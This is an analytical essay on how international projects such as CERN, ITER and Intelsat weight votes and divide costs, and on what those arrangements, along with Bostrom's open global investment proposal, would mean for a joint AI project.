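Attendance can change the result, because the 70 per cent test counts only the contributions of the states present. If Spain stayed away, Britain and France would together provide 30.15 per cent of those contributions and could block the budget.

The 51 per cent test limits what a poorly attended meeting can do. If Germany, Britain and France all stayed away, the other 22 members would together pay 51.5 per cent of the total. Even Slovakia, which pays 0.53 per cent, could then defeat the budget alone by voting against it.

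The committee approves contract awards by a simple majority of states, with no financial test, so a large payer has no extra power over the decisions that bring money back to its own industry. For supply contracts from March 2026 to February 2027, CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses* classes Germany and Britain as "poorly balanced", meaning that their firms have won little compared with what their governments pay. The host states, France and Switzerland, are "well balanced".

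### Delay without a formal veto

The Council makes the final decision, so the large payers' power in the Finance Committee falls short of a veto. If a proposal needs the committee's support and does not get it, Rule 11(c) of the Council's procedure forbids an immediate vote. The Council discusses the proposal and sends it back, either to CERN's management for changes or to the committee for another look. If the committee declines to support it a second time, the Council may vote. Each state then has one vote, so Germany and Britain together have two out of 25.

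CERN's *Draft Council Resolution on an Additional Double Majority Procedure*, which the Council considered in 2002, records that the Council had never in practice contradicted a recommendation of the Finance Committee, and calls for this restraint to continue.

The restraint makes sense because an outvoted state can give notice and leave at the end of the following financial year. If Germany left, the other members would each have to pay about 26 per cent more to keep the budget at its present level. A majority can adopt a budget that Germany opposes, but an accelerator takes a decade or more to build, and the majority cannot make Germany contribute willingly for that long.

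The members could introduce the financial majority without changing the treaty, by passing a resolution on how the Finance Committee reaches its recommendations. This was much easier than introducing weighted votes in the Council, which would have needed an amendment that every member accepted in writing. Small states had little reason to accept one.

### How the members approved the Large Hadron Collider

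The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's main accelerator, collides beams of protons in a ring-shaped tunnel 27 kilometres long. The members agreed that they wanted the LHC three years before they agreed on who should pay for it.

On 20 December 1991 the Council endorsed the LHC as the right project for CERN. The Director-General, Carlo Rubbia, expected it to cost about 2 billion francs, according to Europhysics News' *Europhysics Notes* (1992). He hoped to take 1.4 billion from CERN's own budget, 400 million from states outside CERN and 200 million from special contributions. The same day, the Council passed its first resolution on a double majority, CERN/1902 (CERN, *Resolutions of Council, Committee of Council, Finance Committee, Scientific Committee and ECFA*).

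By April 1994, 18 of CERN's 19 members had voted for a resolution supporting the LHC and one had abstained (CERN 1994). But when the Council began the formal approval in June, Germany and Britain withheld their consent. Baroness Blatch, a British minister, told the House of Lords that they were waiting for a satisfactory financial settlement, particularly an additional contribution from the host states (Hansard 1994).

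The two governments argued that France and Switzerland gained more than the other members from having CERN on their territory. They wanted the hosts to pay a tenth of the LHC's projected cost of $2.02 billion on top of their normal contributions, according to Down To Earth's *Breaks in particle accelerator* (1994). France and Switzerland resisted through the autumn. According to Physics Today in November, this quarrel was very likely the whole reason for the delay, although some people close to the talks feared that relations in the Council had worsened more generally. That month the British government added tight cost control to its conditions, according to Hansard (1994).

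Adding the LHC to the basic programme required the votes of two-thirds of all members, or 13 of 19, and only two were holding out. The other 17 could have approved it, but they kept negotiating for six months, probably because they did not want to begin a twenty-year project against the wishes of two of the states that would pay most for it.

On 16 December 1994 the Council approved the LHC by consensus. Germany and Britain got much of what they had asked for. France and Switzerland promised voluntary contributions. *Meeting an Unprecedented Challenge* (Foà, 1995) put these at about 200 million francs, roughly a tenth of Rubbia's 1991 estimate. Germany's share of the budget stayed at the reduced level of 22.5 per cent until the end of 1998.

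The Council also froze the members' contributions for three years. From 1998 the contributions would rise by 1 per cent a year, although the members expected inflation of 2 per cent. Lorenzo Foà, CERN's research director, expected the staff to shrink from 3,000 to 2,300 within ten years.

With so little money, CERN would have to build the LHC in two stages. The first machine, due in 2004, would have lacked a third of its main magnets and reached a collision energy of 10 teraelectronvolts (TeV). Adding the missing magnets would have raised this to the full 14 TeV by 2008. The members agreed to review the plan by the end of 1997 and to build the whole machine at once if outside states had offered enough money.

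### When two-thirds became 70 per cent

The 70 per cent rule was part of the same settlement. CERN (1994) announced it alongside the LHC's approval, the host states' contributions and the German discount, and Foà listed it among the terms of the decision. The new resolution, CERN/2074, covered the annual budget, the medium-term plan and the index that adjusts the budget for rising costs.

A CERN draft for committee meetings on 12 and 15 December still set the financial majority at two-thirds of contributions. The Council adopted 70 per cent instead on 16 December.

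Raising the required majority from two-thirds to 70 per cent of contributions made it easier for Germany to find partners to block a decision. Germany paid 22.5 per cent of the budget, so it would have needed allies paying almost 11 per cent to defeat a two-thirds majority, but only a little over 7.5 per cent to defeat a 70 per cent majority. On the 2026 scale, if the threshold returned to two-thirds, Germany and Italy could no longer block a decision together, but every other pair that can do so now still could. Germany and France would still have 33.4 per cent, just above a third.

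The draft gives only a general reason for the procedure, that financial decisions should have enough support from the states that pay. Germany and Britain presumably wanted the higher figure, as they were the members most worried about costs. The Council decided by consensus to build the LHC, and the double majority gave the large payers more control over the budgets that followed.

According to CERN (2000), members of the Finance Committee asked in November 1999 how to interpret the rule. A working group then studied the committee's majorities. The resolution of June 2002, CERN/2450, went further by requiring the support of members paying 51 per cent of all contributions for most of the committee's other recommendations and decisions, except contract awards. CERN expected more members to join, each with a full vote, though most would contribute little.

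Under the 2002 text, a state that pays less because of a discount or arrears also has less weight in the financial count. Under the same text, the 51 per cent test was to end when CERN finished building the LHC. CERN started the machine in 2008, but the test was still in the committee's terms of reference in 2022.

### Money from outside, and a demand from inside

States outside CERN made it possible to build the LHC in one stage. Canada, India, Japan and Russia signed agreements to take part, according to CERN's *Switching on the Large Hadron Collider*. The Council approved the full machine at the end of 1996. The United States joined in 1997, four years after Congress cancelled a larger American collider.

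None of these countries received a vote in the Council. CERN reported that the Council was willing to create an associate status, which would give outside states that paid for the LHC a voice in planning and running it. Associate members can now attend and speak at the Finance Committee, but they cannot take part in formal votes. India, an associate, pays 18.9 million francs in 2026, more than 11 of the 25 full members pay. A country needs full membership to get a vote at CERN, however much it pays.

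The 1994 agreement was already under strain by August 1996, when, according to CERN, one member asked to pay less. Times Higher Education's *Collider slides off course* (1996) identified the member as Germany and described its demand for an 8.5 per cent cut as non-negotiable. The other members decided that any reduction should apply to everyone. Compared with the 1994 plan, they cut contributions by 7.5 per cent for 1997, 8.5 per cent for the next three years and 9.3 per cent after that. The LHC kept its funding, so the savings had to come from the rest of the laboratory.

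Germany therefore changed everybody's budget with one vote out of 19. It did not need a larger vote, because the others could not easily replace its money. This weakens both the claim that equal votes let small payers impose their decisions on a large one and the claim that they give members equal power. Perhaps the best defence of CERN's rule is that it forced Germany to persuade the others, who could at least insist that every member got the same relief.

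### The decision on the next collider

CERN's next collider may test the rules again. The leading proposal is the Future Circular Collider, a ring about 91 kilometres long. CERN's 2025 feasibility study estimated that the first machine in the tunnel would cost about 15 billion francs, or about twelve years of total member contributions at the 2026 level. In December 2025 a group of experts recommended it as the preferred option in their proposals for the new European strategy for particle physics. The Council passed its resolution on the strategy on 22 May 2026.

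The strategy sets priorities but does not commit the members to building anything. CERN has been planning for a decision on construction around 2028. A new programme will need the votes of 17 of the 25 members. If the project goes through the Finance Committee outside the medium-term plan, it will also have to pass the committee's 70 per cent and 51 per cent tests. In that case, Germany and any one of Britain, France or Italy could hold it up.

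CERN is also looking beyond its members for money. In December 2025 private donors pledged about €860 million towards the new collider. The Convention allows CERN to accept gifts whose conditions are consistent with its purposes, but gives donors no vote. A CERN brochure quotes Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, which says that refinancing CERN should be "a top EU priority". The European Union has no vote in the Council either, because only states can be members. If the EU paid for much of the new collider, it could become one of the largest contributors and still depend on EU member states to represent it in the Council.

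### The case for a "CERN for AI"

People who call for a "CERN for AI" have usually had CERN's scale and openness in mind. In 2017 the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed an international AI project on the scale of CERN, whose results would be a public good. He thought university laboratories were too small for the work and companies had other priorities. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, compared her proposed AI gigafactories to CERN. These would be large computing centres funded jointly by governments and companies, and she wanted scientists and smaller firms to be able to use them, not only the biggest companies.

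Neither proposal included a voting rule. A planner could copy CERN's shared facility and open research but give members unequal votes, so one vote per state needs a separate justification.

One argument is that equal votes would attract countries with good researchers but little money and few chips. These countries would have a reason to send their best people to a joint laboratory if they had a real say in what it studied. The project's members could also claim that it represented more than the country that paid for most of it, which would matter if they wanted others to follow its safety standards.

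With equal votes, the members would also argue less about what their computing time was worth, because under CERN's basic rule its value would affect only how they divided the cost. This advantage would shrink if the project also copied CERN's financial majority, because the members would have to agree on the value of every contribution before they could calculate that majority.

CERN's programmes may be the most useful part of its governance for an AI project. All members could fund research on testing AI models and keeping them under control, while a smaller group paid to train large models. Each group would vote on its own work. Starting a programme or changing its definition would need the approval of two-thirds of all members, so the wider membership would keep some power over the smaller group.

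The Convention does not provide for companies, however. Under a strict version of CERN's rule, the private partners in the European Future AI Initiative would be donors without votes, and they might not pay on those terms. CERN's rules would also work differently if one member paid for most of the project, because a state contributing more than 30 per cent of the funds could block a financial recommendation alone.

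### Secrecy and military work

CERN publishes its results and does no military work. Critics of the comparison doubt that an AI project could follow either rule. Publishing a model that the members meant to sell would destroy much of its commercial value, and could be dangerous if the model could help someone design a weapon.

An organisation can give each member state one vote and still keep secrets. States had equal votes in Intelsat's Assembly, but Intelsat reserved its inventions and technical data for its members and its own purposes.

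CERN's openness makes equal votes easier for large contributors to accept, because members have little to fight over once an experiment is finished. Members of a secret AI project would have to decide who could use the model, for what purposes, and whether to release it. Each of those decisions could be worth more than a year's budget.

CERN's default majority would be a poor way to decide whether to release a model. A simple majority decides every matter the Convention does not list, and the thirteen members needed for a majority may together pay only an eighth of the costs. Although the Council could reverse its policy the year after a bad purchase, nobody could recall the copies of a model once it had been released.

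An AI project could require unanimity to release a model, as CERN does to admit new members. That would protect members that feared misuse, but it would also let one government keep a harmless model secret for commercial reasons. The treaty could partly avoid this problem by setting different rules for safety research and for powerful models. It could require the project to publish its safety research, including faults found in its own models, unless two-thirds of all members voted to withhold a particular result. Releasing a powerful model could require a large majority of member states that also provided a large majority of the funding.

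CERN's ban on military work would be harder for an AI project to copy. The ban covers only what CERN itself does, so armies can still read its published papers. The founders could accept that because research on high-energy particles offered armies little of immediate use. A general-purpose AI model might be useful to an army as soon as it was finished, even if the laboratory had done no military work. The members would need rules about how governments used the model, and some way to check that governments obeyed them.

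The Convention also requires members to help CERN exchange scientific and technical information, but it lets them withhold information if they consider that sharing it would harm their national security. This exception has little effect on CERN, because a physics laboratory can work without defence secrets. In an AI project, the country with the most advanced models could use the same wording to withhold the knowledge that its partners had joined to obtain. The partners' equal votes would apply only to the joint work and would not give them access to the best work being done elsewhere.

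Politics can restrict cooperation even when there are no secrets to protect. Russia was one of the countries that agreed to help with the LHC. In December 2023, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Council resolved to end CERN's cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus.

The case for copying CERN is therefore strongest for research that the members would be willing to publish anyway, such as methods for testing AI systems, models for science, and common safety standards. A laboratory for such work could adopt most of the Convention as it stands. A project to build the most capable models would have to rewrite the articles on publication and military use, and its largest contributors would probably ask for more protection than a committee that can delay a budget would give them.

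## The case for contributions in kind: ITER

Intelsat and CERN collected money from their members and spent it centrally. ITER's members divided the machine among themselves, and each supplies its share of the parts. The governments that pay for the work therefore keep much of the control over it, whatever the Council decides.

### How the members split the cost

The European Union takes part in ITER through Euratom, its atomic energy community. Six prospective members agreed in the *Joint Declaration by the Representatives of the Parties to the ITER Negotiations* (June 2005) that the host would pay half the construction cost and the others a tenth each. India joined the talks that December, and with India as a seventh member the promised shares added up to 110 per cent of the cost.

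The negotiators dealt with the surplus by dividing the cost into elevenths, according to their final report, included in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006). Euratom contributes five elevenths and each of the others contributes one. The extra tenth became a reserve, which the Council can use if all members agree.

ITER counts contributions in its own unit of account, worth $1,000 at January 1989 prices. The members estimated construction at about 3.58 million units, or $3.58 billion at those prices.

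| Member | Share of construction | Construction contribution (units) | Share of operating costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom | 45.46% | 1,626,230 | 34% |
| Japan and the United States, each | 9.09% | 325,245 | 13% |
| China, India, Korea and Russia, each | 9.09% | 325,245 | 10% |

Euratom's true share is somewhat higher because, as host, it also pays to prepare the site. It bears any material increase in construction costs that results from France tightening its safety rules after ITER first applies for a licence.

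According to the European Commission, members provide more than 80 per cent of the construction resources in kind, including the staff they lend. The figure of about 90 per cent in slides by the ITER Organization (2026) covers only the machine. Cash pays mainly for the central staff, some research and the parts ITER buys itself.

### One component, from agreed value to credit

An international design team had estimated the cost of the whole ITER machine by 2001. In 2006 the negotiators divided the machine into about 90 packages and assigned the United States 16 per cent of the diagnostics, the instruments that monitor the plasma. The US share includes an instrument that measures the plasma's temperature from the microwaves its electrons give off.

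Next, the ITER Organization, which designs and assembles the machine, signs a contract called a procurement arrangement with the member's domestic agency. Each member has such an agency to deliver its contributions. The American agency is the US ITER Project Office, and Euratom's is Fusion for Energy in Barcelona, which the EU's governments set up under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision establishing the European Joint Undertaking for ITER* (2007).

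The contract for the microwave instrument, *Procurement Arrangement 5.5.P4.US.01* (Minihane, 2012), also covers two other items. It values the instrument at 1,443 units, less than 0.5 per cent of what the United States owes for construction, and sets the specifications, the milestones and the credit due at each milestone.

The domestic agency then chooses a supplier, places the order, manages the contract and pays the bills. ITER's staff help choose the supplier and monitor the work.

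When the supplier reaches a milestone, the agency sends ITER the evidence and asks for credit. If ITER does not reply within 45 days, the request counts as approved. If ITER refuses, the agency has 30 days to submit a recovery plan. The United States therefore earns credit in stages, before the finished instrument reaches France.

The agency must deliver the instrument to the site and bears the risk of loss or damage on the way, although the host pays for transport from the port or airport at Marseille. ITER becomes the owner after a preliminary acceptance. For up to two years afterwards, or until the reactor first produces plasma if that comes sooner, the Americans must repair or replace anything that proves defective. The arrangement is complete when ITER issues the last credit note.

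The United States receives the same 1,443 units whether the instrument costs twice or half as much as expected. Manufacturing costs differ between countries and exchange rates change over a decade of construction, so the ITER Organization uses fixed units to keep the shares stable. Two members that each supply an eleventh of ITER may therefore spend very different amounts, and a country with low wages and an experienced industry can earn its credit for less.

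The values are not completely fixed. Under draft regulations from 2006, a member can ask the Council for a remedy if a change in ITER's design raises the member's costs beyond a set limit. The member must prove the increase and show that it cannot absorb it.

### What the Council decides, and how

The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) took effect in October 2007. Its Article 6 contains four different rules for the Council's decisions:

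| Rule | Main matters |
|---|---|
| Unanimity | The Director-General; the total budget for each phase; cost shares; the main management structure and staff numbers; the staff and resource regulations; new members; proposed amendments to the treaty; loans; cooperation with outsiders; policy on peaceful use; compensation for damage; waivers of immunity; the voting weights |
| Consensus if possible, otherwise a weighted vote | The annual budget within the agreed total; yearly updates of the project plan; other senior appointments; additions to the technical design; rules on intellectual property |
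| The same, plus the host's agreement | Public health, nuclear safety, licensing and environmental protection |
| Council approval, plus the consent of the members concerned | Moving work from one member to another |

The first row covers most of the decisions a government would fight over. India can block an increase in the total budget as easily as Euratom can, though India pays only a fifth as much. Weighted votes apply mainly to running the project from year to year, after the members have unanimously agreed on its size, cost and leadership.

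The host's veto comes from Article 14, which requires ITER to obey French safety and environmental laws. Without the veto, the other members could vote for something that French regulators would then forbid. Euratom, which the treaty treats as the host, holds the veto, although France grants the licences.

### The weights and what they are worth

Article 6 requires votes to reflect contributions, but the numbers are in the Council's rules of procedure. The adopted rules do not appear to be public. A draft that the negotiators endorsed in April 2006 gives Euratom three votes during construction and the other six members one each, and a decision needs six of the nine votes. During operation, Euratom has six votes, Japan and the United States three each, and the other four members two each. A decision then needs eleven of the twenty votes, cast by at least four members. The Council could have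 changed these figures before adopting the rules, but only if every member agreed.

Euratom would pay 45 per cent of the construction cost and cast 33 per cent of the votes. To see what Euratom lost by having a smaller share of the votes than of the cost, suppose votes had matched the cost shares, with five for Euratom and one for each of the others.

With a simple majority, six of the eleven votes would pass a decision. Euratom would need just one partner, and the others could outvote it only if all six agreed. The Banzhaf index measures a member's voting power by the number of winning coalitions that would fail if it left. That number would be 62 for Euratom and two for each of the other six members, so Euratom would have 62 out of 74, or 84 per cent, of the voting power.

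With a two-thirds majority, a decision would need eight votes. Euratom would gain a veto, since the other six members could not reach eight without it. But its share of the voting power would fall by half, because it would need three partners instead of one to pass a decision, and each partner's vote would therefore be decisive more often.

| Rule | Euratom's votes | Votes needed | Euratom's power | Power of each other member | Who can outvote Euratom? |
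|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact cost shares, simple majority | 5 of 11 | 6 | 84% | 2.7% | All six others together |
| Exact cost shares, two-thirds | 5 of 11 | 8 | 41% | 9.8% | Nobody |
| Draft rule, construction | 3 of 9 | 6 | 38% | 10.3% | All six others together |
| Draft rule, operation | 6 of 20 | 11, from at least four members | 28% | 12% | Any five others |

The threshold affects Euratom's voting power far more than the shares do. Raising it from a simple majority to two-thirds reduces that power by 43 percentage points. Cutting Euratom's votes from 45 to 33 per cent of the total, with the threshold still at two-thirds, reduces it by only three more points, although it also removes the veto.

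The extra votes for Japan and the United States during operation give them no additional voting power. Because a decision needs four members, Euratom needs three partners, and any three are enough. Without Euratom, a decision needs five of the other members, and any five have enough votes. A member with three votes is therefore decisive as often as a member with two. If the draft did not require four members, Euratom and Japan could pass a decision with any one partner, and the third vote would matter.

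### What Japan received when France got the site

By December 2003 the members had two candidate sites, Cadarache in France and Rokkasho in Japan, and neither side would give way. There was no Council yet and no vote that could have settled the matter, so the two sides negotiated what the loser would receive.

The terms are in the European Union and Japan's *Joint Paper* (2005), which refers throughout to "the Host" and "the non-Host" without naming either. It bears the date 5 May 2005, nearly eight weeks before ministers met in Moscow and declared that Euratom would be the host and Japan the non-host. Japan obtained:

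- the right to supply 20 per cent of the components in return for 10 per cent of the cost, because Euratom would buy the difference from Japanese industry out of its own half;
- 20 per cent of the staff posts, again twice its contribution;
- European support for a suitable Japanese candidate as Director-General;
- some headquarters functions, including many of the Council's meetings;
- €339 million from Europe for joint fusion projects in Japan, which Japan would match;
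- European support for building a later demonstration reactor in Japan, if countries built one together.

The host also promised to accept weighted voting "that would preclude its predominance". Euratom's low weight in the draft rules was therefore one of the concessions it made to get the site.

Euratom kept its promise about the Director-General first. In November 2005 the negotiators unanimously accepted Japan's nominee, Kaname Ikeda, then the country's ambassador to Croatia, according to the US Department of Energy's *Fifth Preparatory Meeting* (2005).

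Japan also got the industrial work. The 2006 allocation, which the European Commission attached to its proposal, gave Japan about two elevenths of the components supplied in kind, or 18 per cent. Each of the other members except Euratom received about half as much. In March 2026, however, Japan had less than half the share of staff posts it had bargained for. According to the ITER Organization, the largest group, presumably the Europeans, made up 62.6 per cent of ITER's 1,091 staff, and no other group exceeded 9.4 per cent. Euratom could buy components from Japanese firms, but it could not make Japanese engineers move to Provence, and the treaty requires ITER to appoint people on their qualifications.

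The EU's governments had made a similar bargain among themselves in November 2003. They chose Cadarache as their candidate site and decided that Euratom's domestic agency would go to Spain, which had offered a site of its own.

Japan's gains were worth more than any plausible number of votes, because even 20 per cent of the Council's votes would not have guaranteed Japanese firms a single contract. Members of a joint project can use work, posts and money for other projects to compensate a partner that loses a decision. Contributions in kind make this easier because the work is already divided into pieces that members can trade.

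### Why governments might prefer to pay in parts

German and British firms win little work from CERN relative to what their governments pay. ITER's members avoid this problem because they contribute in kind, by giving work to their own firms.

Each member also learns to make the technology. To achieve this, the negotiators divided some parts in ways no ordinary buyer would choose. The 2006 allocation splits the superconducting cable for one set of magnets between six members, with shares ranging from 25 per cent for Japan to 7 per cent for China. According to the ITER Organization's *Sharing the ITER pie*, the six agencies then send their cable to factories in only two members to be wound into coils. A single supplier would have been simpler to manage, but only one member would have learned to make the cable.

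American fusion scientists confirm the benefit in the *Report of the US ITER Research Program Research Needs Workshop* (2023), which says that ITER has created industrial processes and supply chains that a fusion power plant will eventually need. But the report also calls for fewer barriers to ITER's technical information, so that the United States does not have to relearn ITER's costly lessons. Members have equal rights to information under the treaty, but in practice an engineer who has built a magnet knows much more about magnets than about the parts that other countries made.

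Perhaps the strongest argument for contributions in kind is that they let rivals take part without trusting one another with much money. China, Russia and the United States each keep their funds, factories and most of their engineers at home. If relations break down, a member loses the parts it has delivered and some cash, but its partners never had its whole contribution to spend. The same reasoning might appeal to governments willing to lend chips or data centres to a joint AI project but not to hand over billions in cash.

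ITER's record gives this argument some support. According to ITER, all seven members sent senior representatives to its Council in November 2025, almost four years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reports that on-schedule deliveries of key components showed that all members supported the project. CERN, by contrast, decided to end its cooperation with Russia. The two cases are not quite comparable, because Russia was a full member of ITER and only an outside partner of CERN. The other members may also have kept working with Russia partly because they needed its components.

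### Can one member hold up the machine?

That dependence is the main objection to the model. A member that makes an essential part can stop the project by failing to deliver it, however few votes it has. The United States makes the central solenoid, the magnet that drives the electric current through the plasma. The United States has one vote in nine under the draft rules, and the solenoid accounts for 1.1 per cent of the construction estimate, but ITER cannot work as designed without it. The United States in turn depends on Japan for all the solenoid's superconducting cable.

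Every member has at least one such part. These examples come from the 2006 allocation:

| Member | A part assigned to it alone | Share of the construction estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Euratom | Concrete buildings | 9.0% |
| Japan | Cable for the central solenoid | 2.5% |
| India | Cryostat, the vacuum vessel around the whole machine | 2.2% |
| Russia | Switches and discharge circuits for the power supply | 1.9% |
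| United States | Central solenoid | 1.1% |
| Korea | Thermal shield | 0.8% |
| China | Feeders that connect the magnets to their supplies | 0.7% |

The ITER Council can reassign a part to another member only if the members concerned agree, so even a vote of eight to one could not take the solenoid away from the United States. A government could also withhold a finished part by refusing the export licence that its domestic agency must obtain. A factory that falls behind by accident delays the project just as a deliberate refusal would. ITER is many years late, though people disagree about how much of the delay came from dividing the work among members.

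Defenders of the model can answer that mutual dependence deters members from withholding their parts. If the United States withheld the solenoid, its other contributions would be wasted too, and India could withhold the next piece of the cryostat. This deterrent works well while every member wants the reactor, but badly against a government that has lost interest, because that government would lose the least from a stoppage and can therefore make the most credible threat to cause one.

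The members also agreed on a financial remedy. If a domestic agency cannot supply a part and no recovery plan is acceptable, the agency must pay ITER the full cost of buying the part elsewhere, including the cost of taking over the contract. The fixed credit does not limit this payment, so if the microwave instrument cost three times its agreed value, the American agency would have to pay all of it. The remedy should deter a member that hoped to save money by defaulting. But cash cannot replace a one-off magnet quickly, and a government that refused to deliver might also refuse to pay. Article 25 offers mediation or another procedure the parties to a dispute agree on, so no court can automatically order payment.

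No member could withdraw during the treaty's first ten years, and the host cannot withdraw at all. A member that leaves still owes its contribution to construction. These rules discourage withdrawal, but they do not ensure that a half-built component gets finished.

A project can also order important parts from two members. Europe and Japan both make the large coils that surround ITER's plasma chamber, ten in Europe and nine in Japan, so if one fell behind, the other would at least have the tools and trained workers to make more. But two production lines cost more than one, and their coils have to match. Ordering every part from two members would lose much of the saving that leads countries to build a machine together.

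Hold-ups can happen with cash contributions too. In 1996 Germany, with only one of 19 votes, forced CERN to cut every member's contributions. But other members can replace missing money if they are willing to pay more, while learning to make a missing part may take them years.

The members could have reduced the danger by letting the Council reassign late work by weighted vote. They probably rejected such a rule because it would have removed one of the main reasons to join. A government that had promised its parliament contracts and technical knowledge could have lost both if its partners outvoted it.

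## The case for shares in companies instead of a treaty organisation

Governments had to negotiate a treaty before Intelsat, CERN or ITER could build anything. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Nick Bostrom, 2025) proposes instead that companies develop AGI and that investors anywhere in the world be able to buy their shares. A country that wanted a say would buy shares too. The government of the country where a company is based would regulate it and promise not to seize it.

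Bostrom thinks the AI industry already works roughly like this. He offers the model for comparison with other plans and is not very confident that it is the best. He intends it only for the years before AI far surpasses human abilities. He takes no side on whether there should be one leading company or several.

### Shares, votes and the host's powers

His main example is a single American company, "AGI Corp", whose shares trade on a stock exchange. Every share earns profits, but some have more votes than others:

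| Class | Votes per share | Possible owners |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Anyone in the world |
| B | 10 | Citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI |
| C | 1,000 | Citizens of the same countries, or founders and other key parties |

The numbers are only illustrative, and Bostrom would like both profits and votes to be widely spread. He suggests that the United States could offer class C shares to countries that helped it restrict exports of AI chips.

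Foreign governments and their citizens, including those of rivals of the United States, could buy shares, perhaps up to a limit of 20 per cent for any one country. A country's share of the votes could be much smaller. Suppose that 90 per cent of the shares are class A, with one vote each, 9 per cent are class B, with ten votes each, and 1 per cent are class C, with 1,000 votes each. The owners of class C would then have 85 per cent of the votes and 1 per cent of the profits, while a country with 20 per cent of the shares, all in class A, would have 1.7 per cent of the votes.

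The host government could ban a product, stop work on more advanced models until the company met safety standards, and vet its technical staff. In return, it would give up the option of nationalising the company, imposing special punitive taxes or forcing foreigners to sell their shares.

A recent share sale shows how far investors' voting power can differ from the money they put in. In November 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, raised $81 billion from the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (CNA, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Foreign states had already invested through funds including Singapore's GIC, one of the largest investors (CNA, *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO*, 2026), and Abu Dhabi's MGX (Fitzgerald, *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*, 2026).

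Anthropic's outside investors cannot outvote its founders. A company owned by the seven founders holds one special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Public shareholders divide the other 49.9 per cent, and Anthropic warns in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. A separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of the company and Google 13.4 per cent, a combined 28 per cent, all in shares without a general vote (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The Europeans held only slightly more of Intelsat in 1964, 30.5 per cent, but they could delay a launch for two months.

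### What the model keeps from Intelsat

Like Intelsat, AGI Corp would give more votes to those who put in more capital, at least within each class of shares. But Intelsat had one investor per state, whose share depended on its use of the satellites. AGI Corp's owners could include people who never used its models, and a Canadian pension fund could vote against the Canadian government. AGI Corp would also have no assembly in which every state had one vote.

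A stock market would also provide a way to value shares, which an AI project modelled on Intelsat would lack. New shareholders in AGI Corp would pay the market price, so the existing owners would have no reason to refuse to sell.

However, small investors would lose some protection in a company. Intelsat's treaties required the largest member to find partners for important decisions. If one group holds most of the votes in a company, the other shareholders rely mainly on the courts, which protect a shareholder's money better than its influence.

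### Bostrom's comparison with CERN and Intelsat

Bostrom's objections to a "CERN for AGI" are mostly practical. Governments would have to fund it on a huge scale, and it would take a long time to set up. The people who now run and own AI companies would probably oppose it, and it might work too slowly to compete with those companies. It would also struggle to keep its research secret, because its staff would come from many countries and some might have diplomatic protection. He grants that it could be fairer to the rest of the world than a purely American government project, and easier for other great powers to accept.

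An "Intelsat for AGI" is closer to Bostrom's own model, since Intelsat was partly a business. It would still need a treaty and public money, and AI companies might prefer running their own projects to working as its contractors. But Bostrom thinks people might see a partnership of governments as a more legitimate developer of such an important technology than a foreign company. He also thinks the members could more easily negotiate to keep their profits free of American tax, whereas a company's taxes go mainly to its home country.

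None of these models would stop rival projects by itself. The Soviet Union and other socialist countries built their own satellite system, Intersputnik, while Intelsat was operating. Bostrom concedes that China might be more willing to give up its own AGI projects for a joint project between governments than for an American company, although he considers both unlikely at present. This difference is important if, as William MacAskill writes for Forethought, most of the benefit of an international project would come from its monopoly on AGI and from making a dictatorship in the leading country less likely.

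Algon (2025), in *Open Global Investment*, turned the comparison into ratings, many of which are Algon's own judgments and not Bostrom's. These are some of them, for the version with a single company:

| | Open investment | CERN for AGI | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support from existing AI companies | Medium | Low | Low |
| Time to set up | Months | Years | Years |
| Massive government funding | No | Yes | Yes |
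| Difficulty of protecting secrets | Medium | High | High |
| Ability to enforce safety standards | Medium | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Concentration of power | Low | High | Medium |
| Who controls it | Host government and company leaders | All governments or the United Nations | Participating governments |

The ratings favour companies on speed and cost but treaty projects on safety standards. A project controlled by all governments seems unlikely to concentrate power more than one controlled by a single government and a few executives. The last row also omits investors, which fits Anthropic's arrangements better than Bostrom's hope that votes would be widely spread.

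Speed matters more the sooner AGI arrives. Bostrom argues that building a capable international organisation could take many years or even decades, while company law and stock exchanges already exist. Anthropic's share sale supports his argument, at least on raising money, because less than four weeks passed between the publication of its filing and its first day of trading. By comparison, the private partners in the European Future AI Initiative have promised €800 million over five years.

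The protections for foreign owners would take longer to arrange than the funding, because Bostrom would ideally put the promises against nationalisation into laws and treaties. A company could raise its money in a month and still lack the assurances that distinguish his proposal from the present industry. Governments can also agree treaties quickly, as they did with Intelsat's interim agreement.

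### How evenly would ownership be spread?

Bostrom also argues that open shareholding would be less unequal than an American government project. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. If the world's people are ranked from those who own least to those who own most, a curve can show what fraction of the total the first 10 per cent own, the first 20 per cent, and so on. The coefficient is 1 − 2B, where B is the area under that curve.

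Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population. If they all had equal stakes and nobody else had any, the curve would stay at zero for the first 95.8 per cent of people and then rise in a straight line to 1. The triangle under it would have an area of 0.042 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.021, so the coefficient would be about 0.96.

Nobody has precisely measured the Gini coefficient for world share ownership. Bostrom starts from 0.889, an estimate for all wealth in 2022, and raises it to 0.90–0.92 because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. In the United States, the richest 1 per cent own 54 per cent of listed shares but only about 35 per cent of total wealth.

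The gap between 0.91 and 0.96 favours companies over a purely American project, but it does not show that they would do better than a treaty organisation. When everyone with a stake has an equal one, the coefficient is just the fraction of people who have none. With rounded population figures, the same formula gives these results:

| Who has a stake | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| US citizens, equally | 0.96 |
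| The world's shareholders (Bostrom's estimate) | 0.90–0.92 |
| Citizens of the nine founders in MacAskill's plan, equally | 0.91 |
| Citizens of ITER's members, in line with ITER's construction shares | 0.8 |
| Citizens of ITER's members, equally | 0.5 |

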